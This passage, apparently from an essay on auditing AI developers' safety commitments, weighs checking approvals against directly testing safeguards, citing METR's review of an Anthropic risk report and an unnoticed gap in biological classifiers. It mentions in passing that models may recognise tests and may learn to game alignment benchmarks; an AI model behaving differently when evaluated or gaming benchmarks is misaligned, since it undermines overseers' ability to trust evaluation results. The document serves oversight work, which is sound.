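| Reviewers cannot read everything | Both | No count of what people read, or of the tools' errors | Planted violations; larger teams | Violations nobody thought to plant |
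| Models may recognise a test | Inherent | Test results without evidence from everyday use | Samples of ordinary behaviour | Problems that have not happened yet |
| The public cannot see the evidence | Both | Redactions or veto rights that nobody explains | A second reviewer; a full report to a regulator | Trust in whoever reads the evidence |

### Checking outcomes instead

Given these obstacles, it may be better to test models and safeguards directly and spend less effort checking who approved what. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report supports this view. METR found a weak argument in the company's reasoning, but relied on test results and the model's record in public use to settle the question that mattered for safety.

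The eleven months without biological classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms are an even better example. A tester could have asked the model a forbidden question on each platform to see whether the classifiers blocked it, perhaps in an afternoon. A reviewer who spent those months checking approvals and publication dates might have found every document in order. A clean compliance opinion could have reassured customers and regulators while the gap remained open, and the review would have taken up the time of experts who could have been testing the safeguards.

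But the tester would have needed a list of every platform, and Anthropic had overlooked the contractor platforms in its own risk assessment. Keeping such a list is an internal process, and somebody has to check that the list is complete. Outcome tests also have other limits. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether a model does well on alignment benchmarks because it is aligned or because it learned in training to game them. Even a sound test can't show whether executives will act on a bad result.

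Whether reviewers should test outcomes or examine the process depends on what the company promised. If it promised that a filter will block certain requests, trying to get past the filter takes less work and is more convincing than reviewing a file of approvals. If the promise concerns a decision, such as whether to continue a training run, there may be no outcome to test until it is too late, and the best evidence available is the records and the accounts of the people involved. A small team of reviewers should probably spend most of its time trying to defeat safeguards and reconstructing the few riskiest decisions, and very little checking that the required people signed the forms.
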